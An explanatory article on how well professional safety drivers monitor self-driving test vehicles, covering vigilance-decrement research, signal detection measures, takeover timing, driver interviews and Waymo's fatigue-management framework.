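# How well professional test drivers watch over self-driving vehicles: vigilance and takeover performance

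## What a safety driver does and how monitoring is measured

A safety driver is a company employee who supervises a self-driving vehicle under test and takes control when it goes wrong. The vehicle drives itself through traffic while the safety driver sits at the controls and watches, rarely needing to use them. Companies test unfinished software this way on public roads, so the safety of everyone nearby depends partly on how well the safety driver stays attentive during long stretches when the vehicle needs no help. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1940s and have found that it tends to get worse the longer it continues. Researchers and companies disagree about whether selection, training, pay and supervision make safety drivers an exception.

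The job has several names. The developer Motional calls it "test operator", Waymo calls it "autonomous specialist", and California's regulations use the term "autonomous vehicle test driver". Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* reserves "safety driver" for someone who normally occupies a driving position, whereas a safety operator may watch or intervene from another seat or remotely.

### A test shift

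Motional's *AV Testing Operator*, an undated posting for a job in Las Vegas, requires the operator to inspect the vehicle inside and out before and after each trip. On the road, the operator runs the data recorders, marks events in the log, works through the engineers' test tickets and reports how the vehicle behaved. Applicants must be able to sit at the controls for up to four hours at a time and ten hours a day. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) reports shorter stints, typically no more than an hour before a break, based on 2022 interviews with 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. Some crews consisted of the safety driver alone, while others included one or more engineers.

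The amount of monitoring also varies between shifts. According to Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, a mission at Waymo may be for mapping or for testing new hardware or software, and it may mix manual driving with periods of pure oversight. During oversight, the specialist doesn't navigate, plan paths or steer, and only has to watch and be ready to take over.

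California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new testing rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In the rule text, *Order to Adopt*, the DMV expects the test driver to monitor the driving environment and to supervise both the vehicle and its automated driving system. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that supervising the vehicle means checking how the steering and brakes respond, while supervising the system means checking how the software reacts to its surroundings. The driver must also be able to immediately perform the "fallback", which means taking over the driving, or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, after a failure or when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for.

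Supervising the software takes familiarity with the vehicle as well as good eyesight, because a driver has to know what the vehicle usually does at a given type of junction to see that it is about to do something else. One driver whom Chu and colleagues interviewed needed about a year to get to know the car. Drivers also had to revise what they had learned after each software update, and the engineers often gave them only a rough idea of what had changed.

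### How the job differs from using driver assistance

SAE International, a standards body, maintains a scale that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver supervises and stays ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system handles all aspects of driving and the driver must be available to take over upon request, according to *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible for driving within limited service areas and needs no human driver there.

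A consumer driver, meaning a private person who supervises the driver-assistance system in their own or a borrowed car, must keep watching at all times. NHTSA says that even the highest level of automation sold to consumers requires the driver's full attention.

Safety drivers mostly work with vehicles designed for Level 3 or Level 4. The level describes the intended design rather than how well the prototype performs. Favaro and colleagues point out that under SAE's standard, a system designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a specialist sits behind the wheel to correct it. Supervising a Level 4 prototype therefore resembles supervising a Level 2 car, because the driver must watch all the time and cannot count on a warning.

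Test drivers differ from consumer drivers in their qualifications and working conditions. The California DMV requires a test driver to have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point, and to have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must also train the driver, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Consumer drivers have no such professional preparation, but they rarely supervise automation for a full working day, and nobody sends them out to look for situations that the software handles badly.

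### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a test car fails to detect a van that has stopped in its lane. The failure starts in the software, where nobody can see it. The driver then notices that something is wrong, decides whether to brake, steer or wait a moment longer, and moves hands and feet to the controls. Finally, the driver has to stabilise the vehicle by stopping or steering it without skidding or swerving into the next lane.

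Some arithmetic with assumed values shows how little time a safety driver can have to intervene. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres a second. If it normally brakes gently for a stopped van, at 2.4 metres per second squared, it starts braking about 40 metres away. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 14 metres. Until the car is 40 metres from the van, it behaves the same whether or not it has detected the van. If it doesn't brake at that point, the driver has to notice, decide and start braking hard within about 26 metres, which the car covers in 1.9 seconds. A driver who brakes on suspicion at 60 metres gains another 1.4 seconds, but will sometimes interrupt a car that was about to brake by itself.

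An alert would help the driver notice a failure, but many failures come without one. Software that has not detected the van, for example, cannot warn the driver about it. In the interviews by Chu and colleagues, drivers of Level 3 vehicles described systems that handed over control in difficult situations, while Level 4 systems went into a safe state, for instance by pulling over, and left it to the driver to step in. Neither kind could handle everything on public roads, so the driver's main duty was to keep judging the risk and take over before it turned into danger. For 23 of the 26 drivers, the automation shut off as soon as they intervened, leaving them to do all the steering and braking.

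The usual measure in this research is "takeover time". *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, measured it from either a critical event or a takeover request, which is an alert telling the driver to resume control. Mean times were shorter when drivers received an audible or vibrating request than when they received a purely visual one or none. A time measured from an alert leaves out how long the driver would have taken to notice the problem unaided. When a vehicle fails without an alert, that may be the longest part of a safety driver's response.

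Supervisors are worst at noticing problems when they are "out of the loop", meaning they have lost track of what the automation and the surroundings are doing. They then respond late or wrongly. Favaro and colleagues report broad agreement among researchers that people who have been out of the loop for a long time find it hard to resume control suddenly. Drivers can be out of the loop even with their eyes open. Favaro and colleagues also cite research in which it mattered whether drivers understood the need to act, not just whether they were looking at the threat or had their hands on the wheel.

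### Measuring a lapse of attention

The "vigilance decrement" is the tendency to miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer a person spends monitoring. The term goes back to work on radar operators, beginning with Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of studies of partially automated driving, groups the ways of measuring it in drivers into two types. Questionnaires before or after a drive ask about workload and engagement. They are inexpensive but depend on memory and cannot show when attention slipped. Measures taken during the drive include eye tracking, heart rate, brain activity, responses to a simple detection task, and reactions to a staged emergency.

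Staged emergencies resemble a safety driver's job most closely, but they yield little data. In nine of the twenty papers the review lists, each drive included a single critical event. One event gives one reaction time, or one crash or near miss, which cannot show what share of hazards that driver would catch or how that share changes between the first half-hour and the second.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of real errors to which the observer responds, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events to which the observer responds as if they were errors. Both are needed because a driver who grabbed the wheel every ten seconds would catch nearly every error but would be useless as a monitor.

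The theory pictures each event as giving the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Real errors give more on average than harmless events do, but the amounts vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The observer sets a threshold, the "response criterion", and acts on anything above it. "Sensitivity", written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and so expresses how well the observer can tell errors from harmless events:

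d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide.

Suppose a safety driver catches 90% of the vehicle's errors early in a shift and takes over needlessly in 10% of harmless events. Sensitivity is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. Two hours later, the driver catches only 75% of errors. We need the new false alarm rate to tell whether the driver has become worse at distinguishing errors from harmless events, less willing to take over, or both.

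| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion (standard deviations above the average harmless event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Later, fewer false alarms | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 1.88 |
| Later, same false alarms | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 1.28 |

If false alarms have fallen to 3%, d′ is about 0.675 + 1.88, still close to 2.56. The driver can tell trouble from normality as well as before but now requires more evidence before acting. If false alarms have stayed at 10%, d′ has dropped to 0.675 + 1.28, about 1.96, and the driver has become worse at telling the two apart. In both cases the driver misses 25 errors in every 100 instead of 10, so the difference doesn't matter to a pedestrian in front of the car. It matters to an employer because instructions or incentives might bring a criterion back down, but telling drivers to act sooner does not restore lost sensitivity.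 It produces more hits, but also more false alarms.

When real errors are rare, drivers adopt a stricter criterion for taking over. Suppose 1,000 events call for a judgement and only 10 are real errors. With the early-shift figures, the driver makes 9 necessary takeovers and 99 unnecessary ones. With the stricter criterion, the driver makes 7 or 8 necessary takeovers and only about 30 unnecessary ones. This feels like an improvement to everyone aboard, but the driver now misses 2 or 3 real errors instead of 1, and any of them could have serious consequences.

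Companies also deliberately change the criterion for taking over. One driver told Chu and colleagues that his employer wanted staff to be less quick to intervene, because an early takeover hides what the vehicle would have done. Another driver's manager insisted that drivers take over at the first sense of trouble. Equally attentive drivers at these two companies would take over a very different number of times.

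The same problem affects the most obvious source of field data, the count of "disengagements", or switches from automated to manual driving. The count combines necessary takeovers (hits) with needless ones (false alarms) and leaves out the failures that drivers missed. The California DMV has dropped its requirement to report every disengagement, saying the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and instead asks about takeovers in response to a system failure. This excludes precautionary takeovers, which makes the figures more useful for judging vehicles. The figures still do not give a safety driver's hit rate, because calculating it also requires knowing which failures the driver missed. Being sure that a takeover was needless requires working out what the car would have done next.

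Because safety drivers have been measured directly so little, three views of them remain. The first is that everyone's monitoring declines over time. *Underload on the Road* argues, about partially automated driving, that holding attention on an undemanding task itself uses up attention. The second is that trained, paid drivers are different. Its supporters can point to the 24 of 26 interviewees who told Chu and colleagues that supervising took much more attention than driving manually. The third is that the job must be redesigned so that safety does not depend on one person's unaided attention, using measures like the alertness checks, added tasks and flexible breaks that Favaro and colleagues propose for Waymo.

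## The case that monitoring decays in everyone

Some researchers attribute the vigilance decrement to the task rather than the worker. Monitoring requires watching for a long time while nearly everything in view is harmless and the events that matter are rare and unpredictable. Safety drivers work under all of these conditions. If the conditions are enough to wear down attention, then training, pay and good character won't exempt anyone.

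The first evidence came from professionals. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips that marked German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on the workload of tank crews and similar teams, the observers missed more blips as a watch went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

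### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth built a stand-in for the radar screen, a blank clock face around which a black pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally the pointer moved 0.6 inches instead, and the participant had to press a key (Judi See, *Vigilance*, a 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories). According to Nir Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer made 12 of these double jumps in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

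Among participants who watched for two hours, detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually until the end. Later experiments with other tasks found similar timing. According to See, the decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Many of the safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed worked for an hour before a break. If the same pattern holds in a test car, they would spend roughly half of that hour at the lower level of detection.

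Mackworth also tried to make people care more about the task. In one condition, a second display showed participants an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. He warned them to be on high alert while it was there and to expect more signals, but their performance didn't improve. This fits the view that the task itself causes the decline. Another result fits that view less well. Some participants kept watch while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when it arrived, so people can evidently recover very quickly some of what they lose during a long watch. A half-hour break also restored performance.

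Monitoring performance declines over time in men, women and even spiders. In a 1978 experiment, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 26 men and 26 women monitor a screen of 16 targets for two hours, with ten signals in each half-hour. Both sexes took longer to notice signals as the session went on, with no significant difference between them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, includes a comparison of humans with spiders. Over three periods of about four minutes each, the humans went from detecting roughly 80% of targets to 70%, and the spiders from 57% to 40%. The two declines may have different causes, but the spiders' results suggest that vigilance can fall without any lack of professional commitment.

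### When sensitivity itself declines

By the late 1970s most researchers attributed the fall in detections to a stricter criterion. They thought sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Psychologists call tasks that require this comparison "successive", such as judging whether a tone is slightly louder than usual. In a "simultaneous" task, such as listening for a tone inside a burst of noise, everything the listener needs is present at once.

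In 1995 Judi See and colleagues challenged that consensus with a meta-analysis of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the unexplained variation in the scores. The average loss was 0.73 of these units and the median was 0.55. These figures look larger than they would against the ordinary spread of ability, because the measure leaves out stable differences between people. The great majority of conditions showed some loss. They concluded that real losses of sensitivity occur in many more kinds of task than researchers had believed.

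The size of the loss depended on the combination of three features of the task: whether observers had to compare what they saw with a remembered standard (a successive task) or not (a simultaneous task), how fast events came, and whether observers judged a physical quality such as brightness or a symbol such as a digit. When people judged a physical quality against memory, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they looked for a symbol and didn't need to remember a standard, it rose to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, faster events made the loss slightly smaller.

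A safety driver often has to judge whether the car is braking later than usual, which seems to require a comparison with memory. The driver makes many such judgements a minute on busy streets and very few on an empty road. Based on See and colleagues' figures, sensitivity would then fall most in dense traffic, but this extrapolates from experiments with flashes, tones and characters on screens.

The finding has critics. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2016 argument by David Thomson and colleagues that starts from the fact that people make almost no false alarms in an easy task. If their criterion for responding then becomes stricter, their hits fall but their false alarms hardly can, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in other animals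 as lures to provoke more false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion had shifted and sensitivity had not. Other researchers objected to their reasoning, and the Dalhousie review agrees that they ignored much of the earlier literature. But the question is still open. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, a 2026 conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues, supports the criterion explanation.

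A third possibility, which the two-part calculation does not separate out, is that a person stops attending for a few seconds and responds to nothing. When researchers applied a method that can separate lapses to a large existing data set, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and they found lapses instead. Lapses may be the worst of the three for a safety driver, because a driver in the middle of one can miss even a stopped van in broad daylight, whereas a stricter criterion mostly leads to missing doubtful cases.

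### Too little stimulation, too much work or failing control

Why attention should fail at all is a separate dispute, and the answer affects what an employer ought to do about it.

The traditional explanation is that monitoring offers too little stimulation. *Underload on the Road* makes this case for partially automated driving, citing one vehicle that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. With so little to do, drivers become less aroused and disengage from the task. The result is "passive fatigue", tiredness that comes from long, undemanding monitoring rather than lack of sleep. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, trace it to the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region that helps regulate arousal. As a task goes on, its rewards shrink and doing it well takes more effort. The region then changes its firing pattern, which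 broadens attention and makes the person easier to distract. If this explanation is right, the dullest drives should produce the worst monitoring, and a moderate amount of extra work should help.

Resource theory makes the opposite prediction, that a busier task should lower performance and make it fall faster. It holds that monitoring is hard work which uses up some limited mental resource faster than the brain can replenish it, so the remedy is to reduce the demands. Grier and colleagues (2003) point out that people give vigilance tasks high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental workload. The theory's weak point is the resource itself, which Chong and Baldwin note still has no agreed definition after decades of research. The resource is hard to equate with the brain's energy supply, because the brain's total energy use barely changes when a person goes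 from resting to working on a task.

Other theorists think people keep the capacity to attend but lose control over where their attention goes. In their view, the goal of watching the display fades, and attention drifts to something more interesting. That should produce lapses rather than a gradual decline, and people should recover quickly when something reminds them of the goal. Mackworth's telephone message fits this account well, but his danger-zone warning fits it badly because it was also a reminder.

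These explanations can all be partly right. Chong and Baldwin treat underload and overload as different states, and call fatigue from heavy demands "active fatigue". A safety driver might well experience underload on an empty motorway in the morning and overload in city traffic after lunch.

### Bainbridge's irony

Besides losing vigilance within a watch, operators can lose skill over months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies they could not foresee. But operators who rarely control the plant by hand get worse at it, and then have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Ironically, the most reliable automation may require the most investment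 in training the people who supervise it.

As a test car's software improves, errors become rarer and the driver gets less practice handling them. Rarity itself also makes errors harder to detect. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals less accurately and more slowly when fewer appear in a given time.

Better software can still make testing safer overall, even if the driver misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors in 100 hours and the driver misses 10% of them, or 10 errors. If the developer then cuts the car's errors to 10 in 100 hours, a driver who misses half of them misses only 5. The danger lies in assuming that the driver is as good as before. A company that applied the old 10% miss rate to the new software would expect 1 missed error instead of 5.

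Safety drivers are partly protected against losing their driving skills because their work can include manual driving, as it does on some of Waymo's missions. But manual driving doesn't let them practice spotting and correcting the software's errors.

### The two Greenlee experiments

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested drivers' vigilance in a simulator at Texas Tech University. In their first experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. They watched for vehicles stopped in unsafe positions at junctions, which the automation could not detect, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that there were 22 participants,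 all young adults.

By the end of the drive, the drivers detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, and they tended to react more slowly to those they did detect. Their false alarms stayed about the same, which suggests they had become worse at telling hazards from non-hazards rather than more reluctant to report them. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. Greenlee called it "untenable" to expect a human driver to provide reliable, attentive oversight.

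The researchers ran a second experiment, with 60 students, to learn why. The car travelled at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road, and each stopped vehicle was visible for about a third of a second. The hazards were the vehicles, about 5% of the total, that jutted 38 centimetres into the lane. The researchers split the students into four groups of 15 to vary the demands of the task. Half of the students passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and the other half every four. Within each half, one group knew which side of the road the next vehicle would be on, because the sides alternated, while the other group had to watch both.

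Detections fell in this experiment too, mostly between the first and second ten minutes. The drop over the whole drive ranged from 6% in the easiest condition to 20% in the hardest. (Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) gives 7% and 21%.) Even in the first ten minutes, the best group caught only about 88% of the hazards. In KTTZ's *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars*, a local radio report, Greenlee put the drop across this line of research at 10% to 40%.

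Students detected fewer hazards when vehicles came faster and when the students could not predict the side. Newton told KTTZ this showed that they missed hazards because the task demanded so much attention, as resource theory predicts. If boredom had been the problem, the busier groups should have done better.

Resource theory also predicts that performance will fall faster when the task is harder. On average it did, but the difference in the rate of decline was not statistically significant, perhaps because the groups were small. The experiment therefore showed that people monitor less well when the task is busier, but it did not establish that overload causes the decline over time.

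It also did not test real monotony. Even the slow groups had to judge 15 vehicles a minute and met a hazard every 75 seconds on average. At the same speed, a driver whose vehicle needs help once in 150 miles would wait two and a half hours. Both versions of the task may have overloaded the students, in which case underload would still be a good explanation of what happens on a quiet road. Workload ratings support this. The students rated their task as heavy work, whereas drivers in several studies covered by *Underload on the Road* reported less workload after partially automated driving than after manual driving.

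The evidence on sensitivity also calls for some caution. The students' false alarms fell along with their detections, so their criterion for responding had become stricter. Greenlee and colleagues still found a loss of sensitivity, but they measured it with A′, an alternative to d′. *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations showing that A′ can fall when only the criterion has changed. The 22-driver experiment does not have this particular problem, because false alarms held steady.

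The students in the harder conditions missed more hazards but did not rate their workload or distress higher than the others did. Greenlee and colleagues suggest that drivers may not notice when heavier demands are impairing them, which would make it risky to rely on drivers to report when they are struggling.

### Untrained students with nothing at stake

An employer of safety drivers could object that the 60 students were too different from its staff. The students took part for course credit, after four minutes of practice, and nobody could get hurt if they missed a car. A safety driver has trained for the job, knows how the vehicle normally behaves and could be in the crash. Some laboratory evidence supports this objection. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, who gave people several hundred practice trials until they could detect the target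 almost without effort. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch.

People who think vigilance declines in everyone point to the radar observers, who were trained and knew that a submarine they missed could attack Allied ships, yet missed more as the hours passed. Mackworth began his laboratory work to explain a failure among professionals, so it seems strange to dismiss the decrement as peculiar to students. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* also summarises a study of four production car models in which non-professional drivers showed a larger vigilance decrement with Level 2 automation than when driving manually.

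The radar observers are good evidence that training and motivation don't eliminate the decline. They are a poor guide to how much training and motivation reduce it, because the accounts of their patrols include no comparison with untrained people doing the same work. The claim about tasks also has exceptions. In several experiments in the 1960s, Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline. Their observers still missed signals, so even a safety driver whose performance held steady all day could be missing too many of the car's errors.

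## The case that trained and paid test drivers are different

People who think safety drivers avoid the worst of the vigilance decrement point out that companies select them, train them and hold them accountable when something goes wrong. They also argue that prototypes make mistakes so often that drivers have to stay attentive.

The fullest evidence for this view comes from Chu and colleagues' interviews with 26 safety drivers in China between March and July 2022. Two researchers interviewed each driver online for about an hour. Seventeen were employed as safety drivers at the time, and nine had left the job.

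### Selection and training

The interviewees had spent an average of 6.8 years driving for a living. Sixteen had worked through gig platforms and eight had driven taxis, while others had been truck drivers, chauffeurs or driving instructors. Their employers wanted experience, quick responses and good driving habits.

Recruits then trained for a few weeks to several months. In the classroom, they learned the basics of the technology, how to control and supervise the vehicle, and what to do after an accident. They practised with a coach or a senior safety driver, first on a proving ground and eventually on complex city streets. Anyone who failed the exams had to retrain or leave. One driver, who had to pass three exams, said about half the group failed.

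*What is their job?*, an undated page for passengers of MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-pooling company, describes a similar programme of simulator sessions, safety training, a special driving test and regular refresher courses. MOIA also asks passengers to talk to the safety drivers as little as possible.

Other employers have trained people much faster. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed the six bus drivers who supervised a self-driving minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023. The researchers' university was a partner in the project. The drivers' training took less than two days and included no formal test, but they already had 4 to 16 years' experience driving buses. The bus company had also checked their records of collisions and passenger complaints before choosing them.

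Selection of this kind probably produces better drivers than average. It is weaker evidence that these drivers are better at monitoring, because the Chinese exams concentrated on responsiveness and driving behaviour, and a candidate who reacts quickly throughout an exam can still lose attention three hours into a shift.

### Responsibility for crashes

Eight of the drivers who spoke to Chu and colleagues said their company would punish or even dismiss them over an accident. Chinese law at the time held the safety driver responsible for the vehicle, so when the software broke a traffic rule, the driver got the penalty points. One driver's company paid some compensation but could not restore the points. A bad record can keep someone out of other driving jobs. Another company held senior drivers responsible for accidents caused by the novices they had trained.

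Safety drivers also share the physical risk. One nearly hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had told him was fixed. The driver said he prayed every morning to come home safely.

These stakes seem to affect when drivers take over. In risky situations, 21 of the 26 drivers preferred to take control even if the car might be making the right decision. In signal detection theory, this is a lenient criterion. It could let them catch more errors than a student would, even if they were no better at telling errors from harmless events. But it cannot help a driver whose attention has lapsed completely.

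Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company's rules on responsibility were unfair. One explained that drivers who take over just before a crash may be blamed for causing it, but have failed to do their job if they don't take over. Others said they would step in anyway, even if it was too late to help and doing nothing would protect them from blame. This suggests they are committed to the job, but it takes experiments to show whether penalties and rewards make people monitor better.

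### Systems that keep their drivers busy

The prototypes may do more than any penalty to keep drivers attentive. Chu and colleagues report that 24 interviewees found supervising more demanding than driving, and that few drivers mentioned their attention fading, even over long periods. Some said they became more focused or more tense as a drive went on. The drivers worked on city streets, and their employers expected them to judge each situation alongside the software rather than leave part of the job to it. The cars drove so cautiously that other vehicles were liable to hit them from behind, so the drivers also had to watch the rear.

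The Oxfordshire bus drivers gave Flower and colleagues a similar account. All six said that supervising the bus wasn't boring, and none reported difficulty concentrating. They had plenty to do. Their first route was a 12-minute loop around a business park, and three of them said they had to take control two to four times per loop, or once every three to six minutes, not counting roadworks and the places where they always drove manually. They also had to press icons on a screen at crossings, look after passengers and swap seats with a colleague every hour or two.

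Robotaxi rides can be eventful too. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) reports 367 cases of emergency braking and 85 disengagements, logged by observers who rode in robotaxis in Wuhan over two weeks. The totals don't give a rate per kilometre, but they give no reason to expect that an operator would have a quiet ride.

If passive fatigue is the main problem, frequent errors should help keep a safety driver alert, whereas resource theory implies that they should wear the driver out. The interviews fit either explanation. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the work was "very brain-intensive" and that he felt very tired at the end of the day.

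### Learning the car, then learning it again

Safety drivers may also have an advantage because they have experience with a particular vehicle and can watch the places where it tends to fail. Chu and colleagues describe how this knowledge develops. Recruits arrive with ideas from the news and social media, and tend to trust the car too much or too little. Training and the first days in the car correct the worst misconceptions, and after that drivers learn mostly by trial and error. One driver had been told that the radar often missed low objects, but he found this hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He felt he had really learned it only after being startled.

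By the time the Oxfordshire drivers moved to a longer route, they could predict where the bus would brake harshly. One routinely took control before reaching a particular entrance to prevent this. Taking over in advance doesn't require a fast reaction. A student in a simulator can't do this because the hazards are placed randomly.

A software update can make some of this knowledge wrong. The car may start to fail at a junction it used to handle, or get through one where it used to have trouble. The drivers in China had no official way to check whether their new expectations were right, so they had to find out on public roads. Their companies generally gave this less attention after the novice period. One driver recalled an update with many strange problems that even the engineers could not explain, which forced everyone to watch very closely.

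Updates could therefore both help and harm monitoring. They make the car less predictable, which gives the driver a reason to stay alert, but they also make it harder for the driver to tell an error from normal behaviour. The danger is greatest when an update changes something the driver has no reason to suspect. The Oxfordshire drivers had some help, because the developer's staff were often on board and could explain what the bus could and couldn't do.

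### Early takeovers and late ones

Safety drivers have to protect people and also produce useful data, because engineers use the record of each takeover to find faults. According to Chu and colleagues, companies that put efficient testing and data quality first were more likely to ask drivers to hold back, while those that put safety first asked them to step in early.

In the earlier example of the stopped van, a driver who spends one second waiting to see what the car will do next has used more than half of the 1.9 seconds available.

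The interviewees said they followed company guidance when little was at stake and ignored it in an emergency. As one put it, "If I feel danger, I will take over control." This is reassuring only if they recognise the danger in time. Telling drivers to tolerate odd behaviour from the car may slow them down, because they get used to odd behaviour that turns out to be harmless. One driver admitted that, out of curiosity, he occasionally let the car keep behaving strangely on an empty road, although he knew he shouldn't.

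In Oxfordshire, the official rule was that drivers should take back control whenever they were in doubt. But the trainer also wanted the bus to drive itself as much as possible, and he encouraged nervous drivers to relax and override it less often. Flower and colleagues report that he considered the drivers' trust in the bus about right, but nobody measured whether their trust matched how well the bus performed.

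### Can drivers judge their own attention?

Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may have been reluctant to admit to neglecting their duty. Nine of the interviewees had left the job and so had less to lose. At least seven of them must have been among the 24 who found supervising more demanding than driving, which makes it less likely that this finding only reflects employees protecting their jobs. The researchers also found some of the drivers through personal contacts and referrals, and they interviewed nobody who had failed the exams.

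A bigger problem is that drivers can work hard at supervising and still miss hazards. The interviewees said that supervising took a lot of attention, but the students in Greenlee's experiments also rated their task as hard work, and they missed more hazards as time went on. Drivers might not know that they missed anything. If a car makes a small error and recovers, a driver who didn't notice it will remember an uneventful stretch of road. Flower and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own interviews, since people's reports of how well they performed don't always match objective measurements.

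Working conditions may also explain the drivers' confidence better than their professionalism does. Chu and colleagues suggest that one reason nobody complained of fading attention could be that the drivers took regular breaks and typically worked for no more than an hour at a time. Busy urban roads could be another reason. Both would presumably help a consumer driver too.

Other test operators have been less positive. In September 2023, He and colleagues surveyed 32 robotaxi test operators in Wuhan, and 14 of them (43.8%) reported feeling bored and tired after driving for an hour. This is also self-report, and a bored driver may still catch every error. But test operators have an obvious reason to hide boredom and little reason to invent it, so their admissions deserve more weight than other drivers' denials. The two studies may not conflict much, because if tiredness tends to set in after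 about an hour, many of the drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed would have stopped for a break by then.

### As interventions become rare

Drivers' need to intervene seems to have fallen during the Oxfordshire trial. On the first route, several drivers had to take over every few minutes. On the second, one driver said the bus failed to cope only once or twice per round trip of about 40 minutes. Drivers still took over more often in heavy traffic or with passengers aboard, but mainly for comfort and to keep traffic moving.

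As their trust grew, the drivers also gave the bus more time to correct itself. One described watching it mount the kerb at a roundabout. He knew it shouldn't be doing that, but he didn't take control immediately because it often went close to the kerb and usually recovered. He was paying attention, but experience had taught him to wait for more evidence before acting, and this time he waited too long to keep the bus off the kerb. Flower and colleagues suggest that the system's limitations may have helped the drivers perform better than they would have with a perfect, fully autonomous vehicle.

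The outsourcing company TaskUs interviewed field operators who take manual control of autonomous vehicles when needed, provide roadside support and help passengers. According to its undated summary, long waits made it hard to stay alert, and sudden emergencies then caused spikes of stress and fatigue. TaskUs also supplies safety drivers to developers, so this is an employer's own study. The summary doesn't separate waiting inside a moving vehicle from waiting for a call-out, so it's only indirect evidence about safety drivers.

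Better software would weaken some parts of the case. Companies could still select drivers carefully, and a crash would have the same consequences for the driver. But drivers would have less to do and would see fewer errors from which to learn the car's limits. They would then depend more on their own ability to stay attentive, which neither the exams nor the interviews measured.

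## The case for redesigning the job

Guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads suggest that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. Favaro and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to fatigue, because drivers have less to do as the prototype improves. They argue that employers should expect lapses from all drivers, however well chosen and trained, and build a system to prevent, detect and correct them.

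The case for redesigning the job is based partly on Waymo's own history, since every Google employee who supervised an early system in 2012 and 2013 had clear lapses of attention. Research also shows that vigilance can drop well before a person feels or looks sleepy, so even a conscientious driver may not notice the change.

Favaro and colleagues wrote Waymo's framework, published in August 2022, mostly as recommendations. The specialists work for outside transport companies, which have the final say on breaks, shifts and retraining. The framework therefore describes how Waymo thought the job should work, but it doesn't establish how test crews work today.

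### The five parts of Waymo's framework

The framework has twenty measures in five groups, the first of which is continued education. Specialists learn what causes fatigue and how to recognise it, and new specialists work alongside a colleague before they qualify to work alone. Their employer reassesses anyone who shows frequent or severe fatigue.

Awareness and reporting consists of short surveys in which specialists rate their own sleepiness, plus several ways to raise a concern without going to their supervisor. Real-time vigilance assessment means watching the specialist by camera. Adaptive scheduling covers shift patterns, extra breaks and moving tired specialists to other work.

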